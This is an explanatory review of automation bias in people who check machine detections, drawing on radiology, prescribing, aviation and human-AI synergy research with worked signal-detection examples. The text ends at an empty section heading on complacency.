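# Automation bias in people who check machine detections: evidence from aviation, radiology and surveillance

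## What does a person who checks a machine's detections do, and what is automation bias?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of searching for and weighing evidence oneself. Psychologists began studying it in the 1990s, in flight tasks with automated monitoring aids, and the same question now arises in hospitals, fingerprint bureaus and police control rooms. In all of these settings, a detector (any system, AI or older) reports whether a target is present or which stored record matches, and a person, the checker, must confirm or reject the report before anyone acts on it. The confirmation step is the point at which the checker makes that decision.

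Breast screening is a typical example of checking a machine's detections. A mammogram is an X-ray image of the breast, and a screening examination usually consists of four, two views of each breast. Software scores regions of the images for signs of cancer and marks those that score high enough. If it marks a small dense patch in the left breast, the radiologist enlarges the patch, looks for it in the second view, compares it with the images from the previous screening round, and judges whether it is overlapping normal tissue or something that needs a closer look. The radiologist also reads the remaining tissue, since the software may have missed a tumour, and then decides whether to call the woman back for further tests or give her the all-clear.

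### Three tasks that go by the name of checking

The radiologist did two separate jobs in making that decision. The first was to judge a single alert at the marked patch, where the detector had already picked the place and the radiologist only had to decide yes or no. The second was to search the rest of the breast, as part of a whole scene on which the detector had marked some places and left others blank. Many checkers only judge alerts. For example, a police officer who receives alerts from a live face-recognition camera makes no decision about the faces that produced no alert.

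Examiners in fingerprint bureaus and face-search units instead choose among several candidates. The examiner submits an unknown face or fingerprint, called the probe, and the system returns a candidate list of stored records that it scores as possible matches, usually ranked by similarity. The examiner must pick the right record or conclude that none of them is right. The true match may be far down the list or missing from the database, and the wrong candidates are on the list because they resemble the probe.

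The mistakes a person can make depend on the job. Someone who searches the whole scene may find or overlook a target that the detector missed, but someone who only judges alerts has no chance to find it.

### The two errors, and the measures behind them

A person makes an omission error when they miss a target because the detector did not flag it. For example, a radiologist passes over a tumour that the software did not mark. A pilot misses a gauge that has gone into the red because the monitoring aid gave no warning. A security guard lets a banned customer walk by when the camera system raises no alert.

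A person makes a commission error when they accept a detector's wrong output. For example, a radiologist calls back a healthy woman because the detector marked normal tissue, an air traffic controller turns an aircraft in response to a false conflict alert, or a police officer stops a passer-by whose face the system has matched to someone else's photo.

Both errors start from a mistake by the detector, and there are only four ways a detector's verdict can line up with the truth:

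| | Target present | No target |
|---|---|---|
| **Detector flags the case** | Correct alert. A checker who rejects it throws away a real find. | False alert. A checker who accepts it makes a commission error. |
| **Detector does not flag the case** | Miss. A checker who relies on the missing alert makes an omission error. | Correct clearance. The checker can still raise a false alarm unprompted. |

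Sensitivity, calculated from the left-hand column, is the share of real targets that the detector flags, and specificity, calculated from the right-hand column, is the share of target-free cases that it clears. The threshold, the score above which the detector shows an alert or a candidate, sets the trade-off between the two. If a hospital lowers the threshold, the software marks more tumours but also more healthy tissue.

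How far a checker should believe an alert depends on the detector's positive predictive value, the share of its alerts that are correct. Sensitivity and specificity don't determine this value on their own, because it also depends heavily on prevalence, the share of all cases that contain a real target. In screening, prevalence is low. A detector with a specificity of 95% still raises false alerts on 50 of every 1,000 healthy women, so if only a handful of women in a group that size have cancer, most of its alerts are wrong however good its sensitivity. Sensitivity and specificity can also be measured for the checker alone and for the checker and detector together, which makes it possible to calculate whether the human check adds anything.

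### Automation bias and its neighbours

The usual definition of automation bias comes from the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who worked together on cockpit automation with NASA. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on automated advice in hiring, quotes their description of people treating a machine's cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", which leads to errors of omission and commission. A heuristic is a mental shortcut. The definition describes a mental process, but an experimenter can count only the errors, which can also have other causes.

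The closest of these is complacency, which means checking an automated system less often or less closely than its reliability warrants. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which develops a questionnaire for the trait, gives three conditions: a person monitors an automated system, looks at it less often than some norm requires, and performs worse as a result. A miss does not by itself prove complacency, because a person who checks a very reliable detector only occasionally may be checking as often as its reliability justifies and will still miss some failures.

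Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, point to experiments in which some people viewed all the information they needed and still followed the wrong advice. These people made commission errors even though they were not complacent in the sense of failing to look. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) nevertheless concluded that complacency and automation bias overlap, that attention is central to both, and that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for the operator's attention.

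Justified reliance is harder to separate from automation bias because the two can look identical from outside. If a detector is right 99 times in 100 and the checker alone would be right 90 times, accepting every output is sensible, even though the checker will then accept the one wrong output too. In *Automation*, a report to NASA on five experiments, Skitka asked whether automation bias is in fact a bias. The design of the experiments helped answer this. Participants learned that the gauges on their screen were always accurate and that the automated aid was not, so anyone who followed the aid against the gauges was choosing the less reliable source. When a checker has no better evidence available, accepting a wrong output may be bad luck rather than bias.

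People can also rely on automation too little. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called over-reliance on automation "misuse" and neglect of it "disuse". When the students in a study by Lyell and colleagues received a correct warning about a dangerous prescription, they overrode it in 8.3% of cases. A checker who rejected everything would never make a commission error but would be useless. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how people work with AI, therefore requires any test of catching AI errors to also measure whether people leave correct output alone.

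### The need for an unaided comparison

An error counts as automation bias if the same person, or a comparable one, would have been right without the machine. A radiologist can't read the same image for the first time both with and without the machine's mark, so researchers compare average error rates. In medicine, they commonly use reader studies, in which clinicians interpret a fixed set of images whose true answers are known. If the clinicians read some images with the detector's output and some without, the difference between the two error rates is the estimate of automation bias.

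The prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues shows how much that subtraction matters. They gave 120 medical students in the last two years of their degree nine fictional patients and a list of medicines to prescribe for each. Every list contained one serious mistake. The software gave no alerts for three patients, correctly flagged the mistake for another three, and for the last three missed the mistake and flagged a safe medicine instead. The students knew that alerts were occasionally wrong, and they could check the medicines in a drug reference within the system.

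When the software failed to flag the mistake, the students missed it in 77.8% of scenarios. On its own that figure looks like a collapse of vigilance. But with no alerts at all they had missed it in 49.1%, so only 28.7 percentage points, a little over a third of the misses, go to the machine's account. The false alerts tell a different story. Students left out the safe medicine in 64.3% of scenarios when an alert advised against it and made the equivalent error in 7.4% when the software was off, so here nearly all of the error came from the alert. (Skitka's experiments had no such baseline, on the reasoning that a commission error is logically impossible without an aid to follow. Counting how often people make the same wrong choice unprompted gets round this.)

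The omission figure is somewhat hard to interpret because the mistake the software failed to flag and the false alert always occurred in the same scenario. A student may have overlooked the real problem because the false alert distracted them, not because the lack of an alert reassured them. Either way, the software caused the extra misses. It also prevented many, since correct alerts reduced the miss rate to 8.3%. Skitka's comparison measured omissions more cleanly. People with an aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while people without one missed 0.18 of the same six.

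Another way to obtain the baseline is to ask each person for a judgment first, then show them the machine's advice and let them revise it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on reliance on AI advice and found that 20 used this two-step order. They also explain how much knowing the first judgment changes the assessment of a checker. For example, a radiologist might clear a woman with cancer after the AI has cleared her too. An older scoring method counts this as over-reliance regardless of the radiologist's first judgment. That is fair if the radiologist saw the tumour at first and then dismissed it. If the radiologist never saw it, the AI changed nothing, and a newer method excludes the case. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) states the underlying rule that nobody can infer reliance from the outcome when the person's initial decision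 already agrees with the AI's advice.

The two-step order has a drawback, because a checker who has already committed to an answer is not in the same position as one who sees the mark from the start. When a workflow shows the marks immediately, comparing aided and unaided readings is closer to the real task.

A study that shows everyone the machine's output has neither kind of baseline. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment of this sort with 2,784 people recruited online. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse-gas figure "according to the AI", and was asked whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves and planted errors in some. Participants caught 82% of the errors that were garbled numbers, but only 31% of those that required an understanding of the reporting rules to spot.

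The experiment doesn't show how much of the other 69% was deference to the AI. All eight groups saw a suggestion, so we don't know how many people would have got the rules right with only the table in front of them. Responses to one item suggest that difficulty explains many of the errors. The AI's figure was correct, but recognizing this took some knowledge of how companies account for purchased electricity, and only 21% of participants judged it correctly. The rest rejected a correct answer, which deference would be unlikely to produce.

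Beck and colleagues varied whether participants had to supply the right value after rejecting a figure. With this requirement, participants rejected fewer figures, both wrong and right ones. The extra effort made them more willing to accept the machine's answer. Their overall accuracy did not fall (it was 68% with the requirement and 66% without), so the requirement changed what people accepted more than how well they performed.

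### How the International AI Safety Report describes the evidence

The same experiment is the leading example of automation bias in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts with advisers from over 30 countries. In it, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. They regard both kinds of error as established for older, non-AI automation in aviation and monitoring tasks. They are more cautious about AI, but report evidence of the bias in highly automated tasks and in assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and say the evidence for generative AI has grown since January 2025. The size and persistence of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and the person's accountability.

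Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment by Beck and colleagues in which people corrected fewer wrong suggestions when correcting took effort or when they liked AI. The effort finding is based on random assignment and is sound within the limits of the experiment. The finding about attitudes is a correlation among the 1,230 participants who had filled in a survey beforehand. Because no participants worked unaided, those who liked AI may simply have been worse at reading the tables. Bengio and colleagues also write that early experience with a system strongly shapes later behaviour. Beck and colleagues tested a version of this by making the first three suggestions all correct or all incorrect, and found no meaningful difference in how people handled the next seven.

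The Safety Report lists proposed remedies such as greater accountability, tasks that keep the user mentally engaged, and "reliance drills", in which an organisation tests its staff for over-reliance. It warns that the usefulness of these remedies depends heavily on context. It also notes that outside researchers have little access to data on how people use these systems in practice, and that few studies follow users for long.

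## When does a human check improve on the detector alone?

A human check improves on a detector only when the checker gets right some of the cases that the detector gets wrong. If a radiologist misses the same tumours as the software and flags the same harmless patches, the check takes time without improving accuracy. A radiologist who makes different mistakes can correct some of the software's errors but can also overturn some of its correct answers, so the value of the check depends on which happens more often.

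### A worked example

Suppose a screening programme examines 10,000 women, 50 of whom have cancer. (Real prevalence is a little lower. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* gives a figure of three or four cancers per 1,000 women screened in North America.) The detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. It flags 45 of the women with cancer and misses five. It also flags 5% of the 9,950 healthy women, or about 498, so only about 8% of its alerts are correct.

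A radiologist then reviews the alerts and dismisses 80% of the false ones and 10% of the true ones. That leaves about 100 false alerts and an average of 40.5 true ones. The radiologist also searches the images without alerts, which contain the other five tumours. Finding 70% of those adds 3.5 to the number found, and finding 40% adds two.

| | Tumours found (of 50) | Healthy women recalled |
|---|---|---|
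| Detector alone | 45 | 498 |
| With a checker who finds 70% of the unflagged tumours | 44 | 100 |
| With a checker who finds 40% of the unflagged tumours | 42.5 | 100 |

Either way, the programme finds fewer cancers with the check than without it. The checker draws losses from a pool of 45 and gains from a pool of five. If the detector's sensitivity is *s*, the checker wrongly dismisses a share *r* of true alerts and finds a share *q* of the unflagged targets, the check increases the number of targets found only if

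*q*(1 − *s*) > *rs*

If a detector has a sensitivity of 90%, a human check increases the number of targets found only if *q*, the share of missed targets that the checker finds, is more than nine times *r*, the share of true alerts that the checker wrongly dismisses. A checker who wrongly dismisses 10% of true alerts would have to find over 90% of the tumours that the detector missed. At a sensitivity of 95%, *q* must be more than 19 times *r*. A better detector is therefore harder for a person to improve on, and the few targets it still misses may well be hard for people to find too.

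The check spares about 398 healthy women a recall. The better checker loses one tumour in exchange, and the weaker one loses a tumour for about every 159 recalls avoided. Overall accuracy, which counts every error the same, is a poor guide when targets are rare. The check raises it from 95% to almost 99%, but a programme that told all 10,000 women they were healthy would be 99.5% accurate. Judging the check therefore requires someone to decide how many needless recalls are acceptable to find one more cancer.

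The example also overstates the benefit of the human check, because it leaves out the new false alarms the radiologist raises while searching the blank images. About 9,450 of those images belong to healthy women. If the radiologist recalls 1% of them, that adds about 95 false alarms. At just over 4%, the new false alarms cancel out the entire reduction in false alarms from the check.

### Signal detection theory and the ideal checker

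The checkers in the example chose how readily to dismiss an alert and how readily to call an unmarked patch a tumour. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of yes-or-no decisions from uncertain evidence, gives a way to calculate the best choice. Tumours usually look more suspicious than normal tissue, but some look harmless and some normal tissue looks alarming. The theory represents the two groups as overlapping bell curves along a scale of evidence. The distance between their peaks in standard deviations is called d′ ("d-prime") and measures how well someone can tell targets from everything else. The criterion is the point on the scale above which the person says yes.

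A radiologist who becomes more cautious about recalling women moves the criterion up. False alarms fall and misses rise, but d′ stays the same. Only something that improves discrimination, such as a sharper image, can reduce both kinds of error at once. Researchers calculate the two quantities from the hit rate *H* (the sensitivity) and the false-alarm rate *F* (one minus the specificity):

d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

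c = −½ [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(90%) is 1.28. A d′ of 0 means accuracy no better than guessing, and a positive c means a bias towards answering "no". The detector in the example has a d′ of 2.93 and a c of 0.18.

The best criterion depends on how likely a target is. If *p* is the probability of a target and the two kinds of error are equally bad, an ideal observer says yes only when the evidence is at least (1 − *p*)/*p* times as likely to occur with a target as without one. In the example, this ratio is 199 for a radiologist working without the detector. An alert raises the probability of cancer to 8% and lowers the ratio to 11. If the detector gives no alert, the probability falls to about one in 1,900 and the ratio rises to about 1,890.

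In 1985, Robinson and Sorkin turned this reasoning into the contingent criterion model of aided detection. The aid gives its result first, and the person then applies a lenient criterion for reporting a signal if the aid gave an alert and a strict one if it did not. The more reliable the aid, the further apart the two criteria should be. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, describe the model as the standard account of how people use yes-or-no aids.

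Missing a cancer is worse than recalling a healthy woman. If it is 100 times as bad, all three ratios shrink by a factor of 100. After an alert, the radiologist should then recall the woman unless the evidence is about nine times as likely to appear in healthy tissue as in a tumour. Without an alert, the radiologist should recall her only if the evidence is about 19 times as likely to appear in a tumour as in healthy tissue.

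The formulas in *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, a supplement to a psychology paper, give the results of such a policy once these costs are added. A radiologist with a d′ of 2, much less discerning than the detector, would do best alone by finding about 37 of the 50 tumours and recalling about 890 healthy women. With the detector and ideal criteria, the same person finds about 46 tumours and recalls about 333 healthy women, new false alarms included, compared with 45 and 498 for the detector alone. So a checker who finds fewer tumours and recalls more healthy women than the detector can still improve both of its results.

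That result assumes that the radiologist and the software make errors independently. If both misread the same dense tissue, the radiologist's opinion adds less information and the gain is smaller.

### How far people fall short of the ideal

People shift their criterion in the right direction after an alert or a silence, but by less than they should under the model. Bartlett and McCarley point out that little can be learned from this about how people decide, because anyone who tends to agree with an aid, for whatever reason, will appear to shift. They therefore compared people's performance with the predictions of seven strategies.

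In three experiments, participants judged whether blue or orange was the dominant colour in squares of random dots. The task was hard because the dominant colour made up only about 52% of the dots. Participants did it alone and with an aid that was right 93% of the time. In one experiment the aid only named a colour, and in the other two it also indicated how strong its evidence was.

The table below applies some of the strategies to an invented participant who judges 80% of images correctly without the aid, has no bias towards either colour and makes errors independently of the aid.

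| What the person does with a 93%-reliable aid | Images judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Combines the aid's strength of evidence with their own in the best possible way | 95.5% |
| Hears only the aid's verdict and shifts the criterion ideally | 93.9% |
| Always copies the aid | 93% |
| Sides with the aid in 93% of disagreements | 92.1% |
| Settles each disagreement by a coin flip | 86.5% |
| Ignores the aid | 80% |

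In Bartlett and McCarley's experiments, people's performance with the aid fell well short of the ideal and came closest to the two least efficient of the seven strategies. Showing the aid's strength of evidence made little difference. In *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, the two researchers changed the format of the aid's cues and again found no improvement.

In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task*, Boskemper, Bartlett and McCarley (2022) used a task closer to a security checkpoint than the one with dots. People searched coloured X-ray images of luggage for a knife, with a 93%-reliable aid that displayed its verdict as text. Three experiments varied when the verdict appeared, how certain participants could be about the target's appearance, and how often a knife was present. None of these changes made much difference.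 Of the strategies considered, performance was closest to the worst, which was deferring to the aid half the time, and it was much further from the ideal than in the task with dots. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024) extends the pattern to comparing pairs of faces.

These results show that people perform, on average, as if they flipped coins, not that they actually do. They also aren't a pure case of automation bias. In the invented example, the aid is right and the person wrong on 18.6% of images, and the reverse is true on 5.6%. Someone who flipped a coin to settle these disagreements would accept the aid's wrong verdict on 2.8% of images and reject its correct verdict on 9.3%, over three times as many.

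A more reliable detector usually improves the joint performance of the person and the detector, but it also widens the gap between what they achieve and what they could achieve. *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (2021) reports that people made nearly ideal use of an aid that was barely better than chance and very inefficient use of a highly reliable one. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (2018), a doctoral thesis that compared aids with reliabilities of 60%, 85% and 96%, explains that the ideal way to use a worthless aid is to ignore it, which people can do. People still performed better with the two more reliable aids than with the least reliable one.

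The table also shows that an ideal checker gains less than one percentage point over copying a very good yes-or-no aid. A careless way of settling disagreements loses more than six points. If the aid also shows how strong its evidence is, the possible gain rises to 2.5 points, but the participants in these experiments did not achieve it.

### Rare targets

The dot task had equal numbers of blue and orange images, but in screening, targets are rare. People miss a larger share of targets when they are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which volunteers searched for a target that appeared in 50%, 10% or 1% of displays. They missed 7%, 16% and 30% of targets, respectively.

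Wolfe and Van Wert proposed two reasons why people miss more targets when targets are rare. People who rarely find anything stop searching sooner, and they demand stronger evidence before they report a target. Eye-tracking supports the first reason, since people looking for rare targets make fewer eye movements and more often never look directly at the target. The stricter criterion is partly sensible, because an ideal observer would also become stricter as targets became rarer, but stopping a search early loses information. Another proposed explanation was that people get into the habit of pressing the "absent" key and press it by accident, but the effect persists when researchers let participants correct such slips.

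*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested the effect of low prevalence on experts at work. Over nine months, the researchers added 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the normal workload of 14 radiologists at an urban hospital. This raised prevalence from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported noticing the added cases. Nine months after the last of them, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a single laboratory session, where prevalence was 50%. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six readers in the laboratory.

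False alarms instead rose from 20% in the clinic to 27% in the laboratory, though this difference could be chance. Taken at face value, the four rates imply a stricter criterion in the clinic (a c of 0.16 against −0.28) and somewhat worse discrimination (a d′ of 1.37 against 1.79). The change in discrimination is uncertain because there were only 50 cancers.

The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than prevalence. In the clinic, a single radiologist read each case during normal work, while in the laboratory everyone knew it was a study. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher with apparently real patients, which would have reduced misses in the clinic. Interruptions and time pressure there could have increased them. A comparison that varied only prevalence is barely possible, because radiologists would notice if half of their patients had cancer, and a laboratory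 study at real prevalence would need thousands of normal images.

A detector raises the prevalence of targets among the alerts and greatly lowers it among the blank images. In the worked example, one alert in 12 is a cancer, whereas the blank images contain one cancer in about 1,900. If low prevalence alone can raise the miss rate to 30%, a checker is unlikely to find most of the few targets left in the blank images, so the 40% in the example may be closer to the truth than the 70%. People who check face matches have a similar problem with rare mismatches. Planting extra targets raises the apparent prevalence, but in an experiment in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* it almost tripled false alarms.

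In Kunar's 2022 experiments on computer marks and rare cancers, groups of 20 people without medical training learned to recognise tumours and then searched 1,000 mammograms, 100 of which contained a tumour. The software marked the tumour in 60 of those 100, marked the wrong place in 20 and marked nothing in the other 20. It also marked a quarter of the 900 normal images, so only about one in five marked images had the mark on a real tumour.

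In the second experiment, when the marks appeared together with the image, participants missed 6% of the correctly marked tumours. Their average miss rate across the three kinds of tumour image was 29%, so most misses came from images where the mark was wrong or absent. They missed tumours most often when there was no mark. The measured miss rate for images with wrong marks is probably too low, because participants only had to say whether a tumour was present, and a yes prompted by a mark on healthy tissue counted as finding the tumour.

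Kunar attributes this pattern to over-reliance on the marks. The 2022 experiments had no unaided condition for comparison. Drew and colleagues included one in related experiments, where people searched for a letter T among Ls, and found that wrong cues did more harm when targets were rare. Kunar's participants were students, and a prevalence of 10% is still about 30 times that of real screening. Later studies have measured how much wrong AI output lowers the sensitivity of practising radiologists.

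### Do human-AI pairs beat the better of the two?

The laboratory findings raise the question of how often a person and a machine together outperform whichever of them is better alone. Researchers call this synergy, and a check doesn't always have to achieve it to be worthwhile. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes three increasingly demanding ways for human oversight to reduce harm: taking over when the AI fails, detecting its errors, and synergy. A checker who removes 398 false alarms is useful even if the programme finds one tumour fewer. But if a pair does worse than the detector alone on the measure that matters, the check needs another justification, such as a legal one.

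Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They compared results using Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation, corrected for small samples. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (g = −0.23). In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a checker does.

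The average combines gains and losses. When people were better than the AI, pairs outperformed both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, pairs did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Both outcomes occurred in one set of experiments in the collection, which used the same interface, the same participant pool and an AI that was 73% accurate in each task. People classified birds correctly 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. They spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, four percentage points below the AI alone.

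Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. That is plausible, but there is also a simpler reason. When an AI is rarely wrong, a person checking it has few errors to correct and many chances to change a right answer to a wrong one, as in the worked example. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference to synergy.

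*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) gives the exact condition for synergy, assuming that whenever the person and the AI agree, their shared answer is the final decision. The pair is more accurate than either member alone if and only if the person is right in most of the disagreements where the person's answer is chosen, and the AI is right in most of those where the AI's answer is chosen. If the AI is more accurate than the person, the condition on the person is enough.

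The analysis used seven sets of clinical data. Clinicians first gave their own diagnosis, then saw the AI's and made a final decision. Five of the seven AI systems were simulations.

| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together | Rightly kept own answer | Wrongly kept own answer | Wrongly switched to the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee injuries on MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 | 21 |
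| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 | 12 |
| Spinal fractures on X-ray | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 | 5 |
| Bleeding risk, colonoscopy | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 | 75 |
| Small-bowel inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 | 61 |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 | 141 |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 | 540 |

Clinicians working with the AI did better than either alone in three of the seven tasks, and in all three the clinicians alone had been at least slightly better than the AI. In the other four, the counts reported by Campagner and colleagues suggest that clinicians lost accuracy mainly by rejecting correct advice from the AI. In the knee study, there were 238 cases where clinicians kept a wrong answer although the AI was correct, and only 21 where they gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one. The pattern was the same in the other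 three tasks. Having to commit to a diagnosis first may have made the clinicians stubborn. Campagner and colleagues instead describe these four results as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

Later work has qualified the 2024 result without overturning it. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on supervising AI, notes that the overall loss disappears when the analysis includes only studies from 2022 and 2023. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, object that most of the experiments gave people no chance to learn in which cases the AI was wrong. The typical participant did 30 trials in one session, with no practice and no feedback on the right answers. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with such feedback.

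In Berger and colleagues' re-analysis, human-AI pairs had an effect size (g) of −0.17 without feedback and 0.12 with it, though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its output (−0.31 without feedback and 0.30 with it). Berger and colleagues acknowledge that this is a correlation, and no experiment in the set deliberately varied feedback. Their argument also offers limited reassurance about screening, where a radiologist may not learn for years, if ever, that a woman given the all-clear had cancer.

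*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) is the original team's new version of the meta-analysis, which AI agents update automatically. Its October 2026 run covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first analysis. Pairs of a person and an AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). The second comparison uses only 54 experiments, and leaving out the outliers reduces the loss to −0.20. All of the studies involve generative AI, such as chatbots, so they are at best indirect evidence about detectors. Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, but other features of those experiments could explain this.

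Human and machine judgments can also be combined without giving a person the final say. Berger and colleagues note that synergy is well documented when a formula combines human and AI judgments made independently. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of this kind, with over 40,000 diagnoses of more than 2,100 written cases, in which nobody had to decide whether to believe the machine. Mixed groups of people and AI models were more accurate than groups of either alone because people and models made different kinds of mistakes, which cancelled out.

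## What did experiments with pilots and air traffic controllers find?

Psychologists first measured automation bias in flight simulators, where an experimenter can make a monitoring aid fail at a chosen moment, leave the correct reading on the screen and count how many people notice. The aids were simple programs with scripted mistakes, and many of the participants were students. The results show fairly consistently that an aid's mistakes lead users to make mistakes too, even when the users have better information in front of them, but researchers agree less about why. Studies of working air traffic controllers have mostly looked at the opposite failure, in which people ignore alerts because so many earlier ones were false.

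### A simulated flight with and without an aid

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people who flew a simulated aircraft with and without a computerised monitor. Skitka's report to NASA describes the experiment in detail, as the first of five. Eighty students each flew eight flights of a little over eight minutes on a desktop computer. Most of their attention went to keeping a symbol lined up with a moving target, using a joystick. They also watched a set of gauges and a map, and had to press one button when a gauge went into the red, another when three gauges did so at once, and a third or fourth when their aircraft passed a coloured marker. A gauge in the red went back to normal after 10 seconds, so anyone who looked away for too long missed the event.

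Half of the students had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. Of the 100 events, it handled 88 correctly, failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction for six. Since the gauges and map were always right, anyone who looked at them could have caught all 12 mistakes.

People with the aid missed 41% of the events it did not announce, far more than people without it. They made errors even more often when the aid gave wrong instructions, following an average of 3.92 out of six. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one person followed none.

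In the abstract of the 1999 paper, Skitka and colleagues write that people without the aid outperformed those with it. That is true of the events at which the aid failed. Over all 100 events, people with the aid did better, as the averages in the NASA report show:

| Events | Handled correctly by copying the aid | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid announced correctly | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
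| 6 that it failed to announce | 0 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 at which it gave a wrong instruction | 0 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The 6.0 is the total minus the other two rows. Skitka scored the last 12 events, which were unannounced, more leniently than the 88 ordinary ones. Any response to an unannounced event counted as noticing it, while an ordinary event required pressing the right button. This probably explains why unaided people scored almost perfectly on the 12 and much lower on the 88.

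Because of the aid, users handled about 11 more events correctly and about six more incorrectly. If the aid's failure rate had not affected how people responded to it, the aid would have stopped helping overall once it failed at about one event in five. But people would presumably have been warier of such a poor aid. The totals also count every event as equally important, although pilots would not.

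The first column is perhaps the more discouraging one for anyone who hopes that a person will catch an aid's mistakes, because people with the aid did barely better than someone who copied it blindly would have. They caught between five and six of its 12 mistakes, but they failed to respond correctly to about five of the 88 events that it announced correctly.

Exaggerated faith in the aid doesn't explain these errors very well. Participants later underestimated its accuracy, estimating that about 82% of its instructions had been correct when 94% were. Those who thought more of the instructions were wrong did make fewer commission errors, but that proves little, because someone who catches a bad instruction has one more to remember. Participants who agreed more strongly that the aid had let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and markers had followed more of its wrong instructions.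 This correlation, 0.66, was the strongest in the questionnaire. In Skitka's next experiment, sharing the work with a second person did not reduce either kind of error.

### Professional pilots and a false fire warning

Professional pilots, who train for years and know the dangers of instrument failure, might do better than the students, who had practised for ten minutes before their flights. *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) tested pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens have replaced most of the dials.

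The pilots flew simulated flights with several planned failures. Sometimes the automation failed to carry out a change correctly, such as a move to a new altitude, and gave no alert. The displays showed what had happened, but a pilot who relied on alerts would miss it, which is an omission error. To test for commission errors, the experiment included a false message that an engine was on fire. Pilots shut the engine down even though its other indications were normal.

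When pilots explained their decisions afterwards, they were likely to remember confirming cues that had never appeared. The message may have made them expect the other signs of a fire so strongly that they believed they had seen them, or they may have filled in the signs later to make sense of what they had done. Interviews after the event can't show which happened. Either way, a checker's sincere statement that they looked at the other evidence is poor proof that they did.

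Mosier and colleagues also varied how accountable the pilots would be for their performance, but this made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation against other cues more often and made fewer errors. This is a correlation, though, which Mosier and colleagues found in an analysis they ran after seeing the results. Being careful may lead pilots to describe themselves as accountable.

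The fire warning also makes it somewhat easy to find bias. Leaving a burning engine running is far worse than shutting down a healthy one, and a pilot who has learned that fire warnings are usually right may reasonably act on one before resolving every contradiction. In a simulator, a needless shutdown has no real consequences. The result shows that trained pilots can act on a message that their other instruments contradict, but one such event with a small group of pilots is too little evidence to estimate how often airline crews do so.

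A later experiment gives a cleaner comparison because it had an unaided baseline. Sarter and Schroeder (2001), as described in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), gave pilots simulated encounters with ice on either the wings or the tailplane. One aid identified where the ice was, and a second also recommended what to do. Pilots made more correct decisions with the aids than without them when the aids were right, but did worse than unaided when the aids were wrong, mainly because they followed the advice even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. Wrong information did more harm when the aid also recommended an action.

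Experienced air traffic controllers showed a similar pattern in simulation when they used an aid that predicted conflicts between aircraft. They performed better and with less mental effort when the aid was reliable, but when it was inaccurate, they were worse at detecting one particular conflict than they were without the aid.

### Complacency and competing tasks

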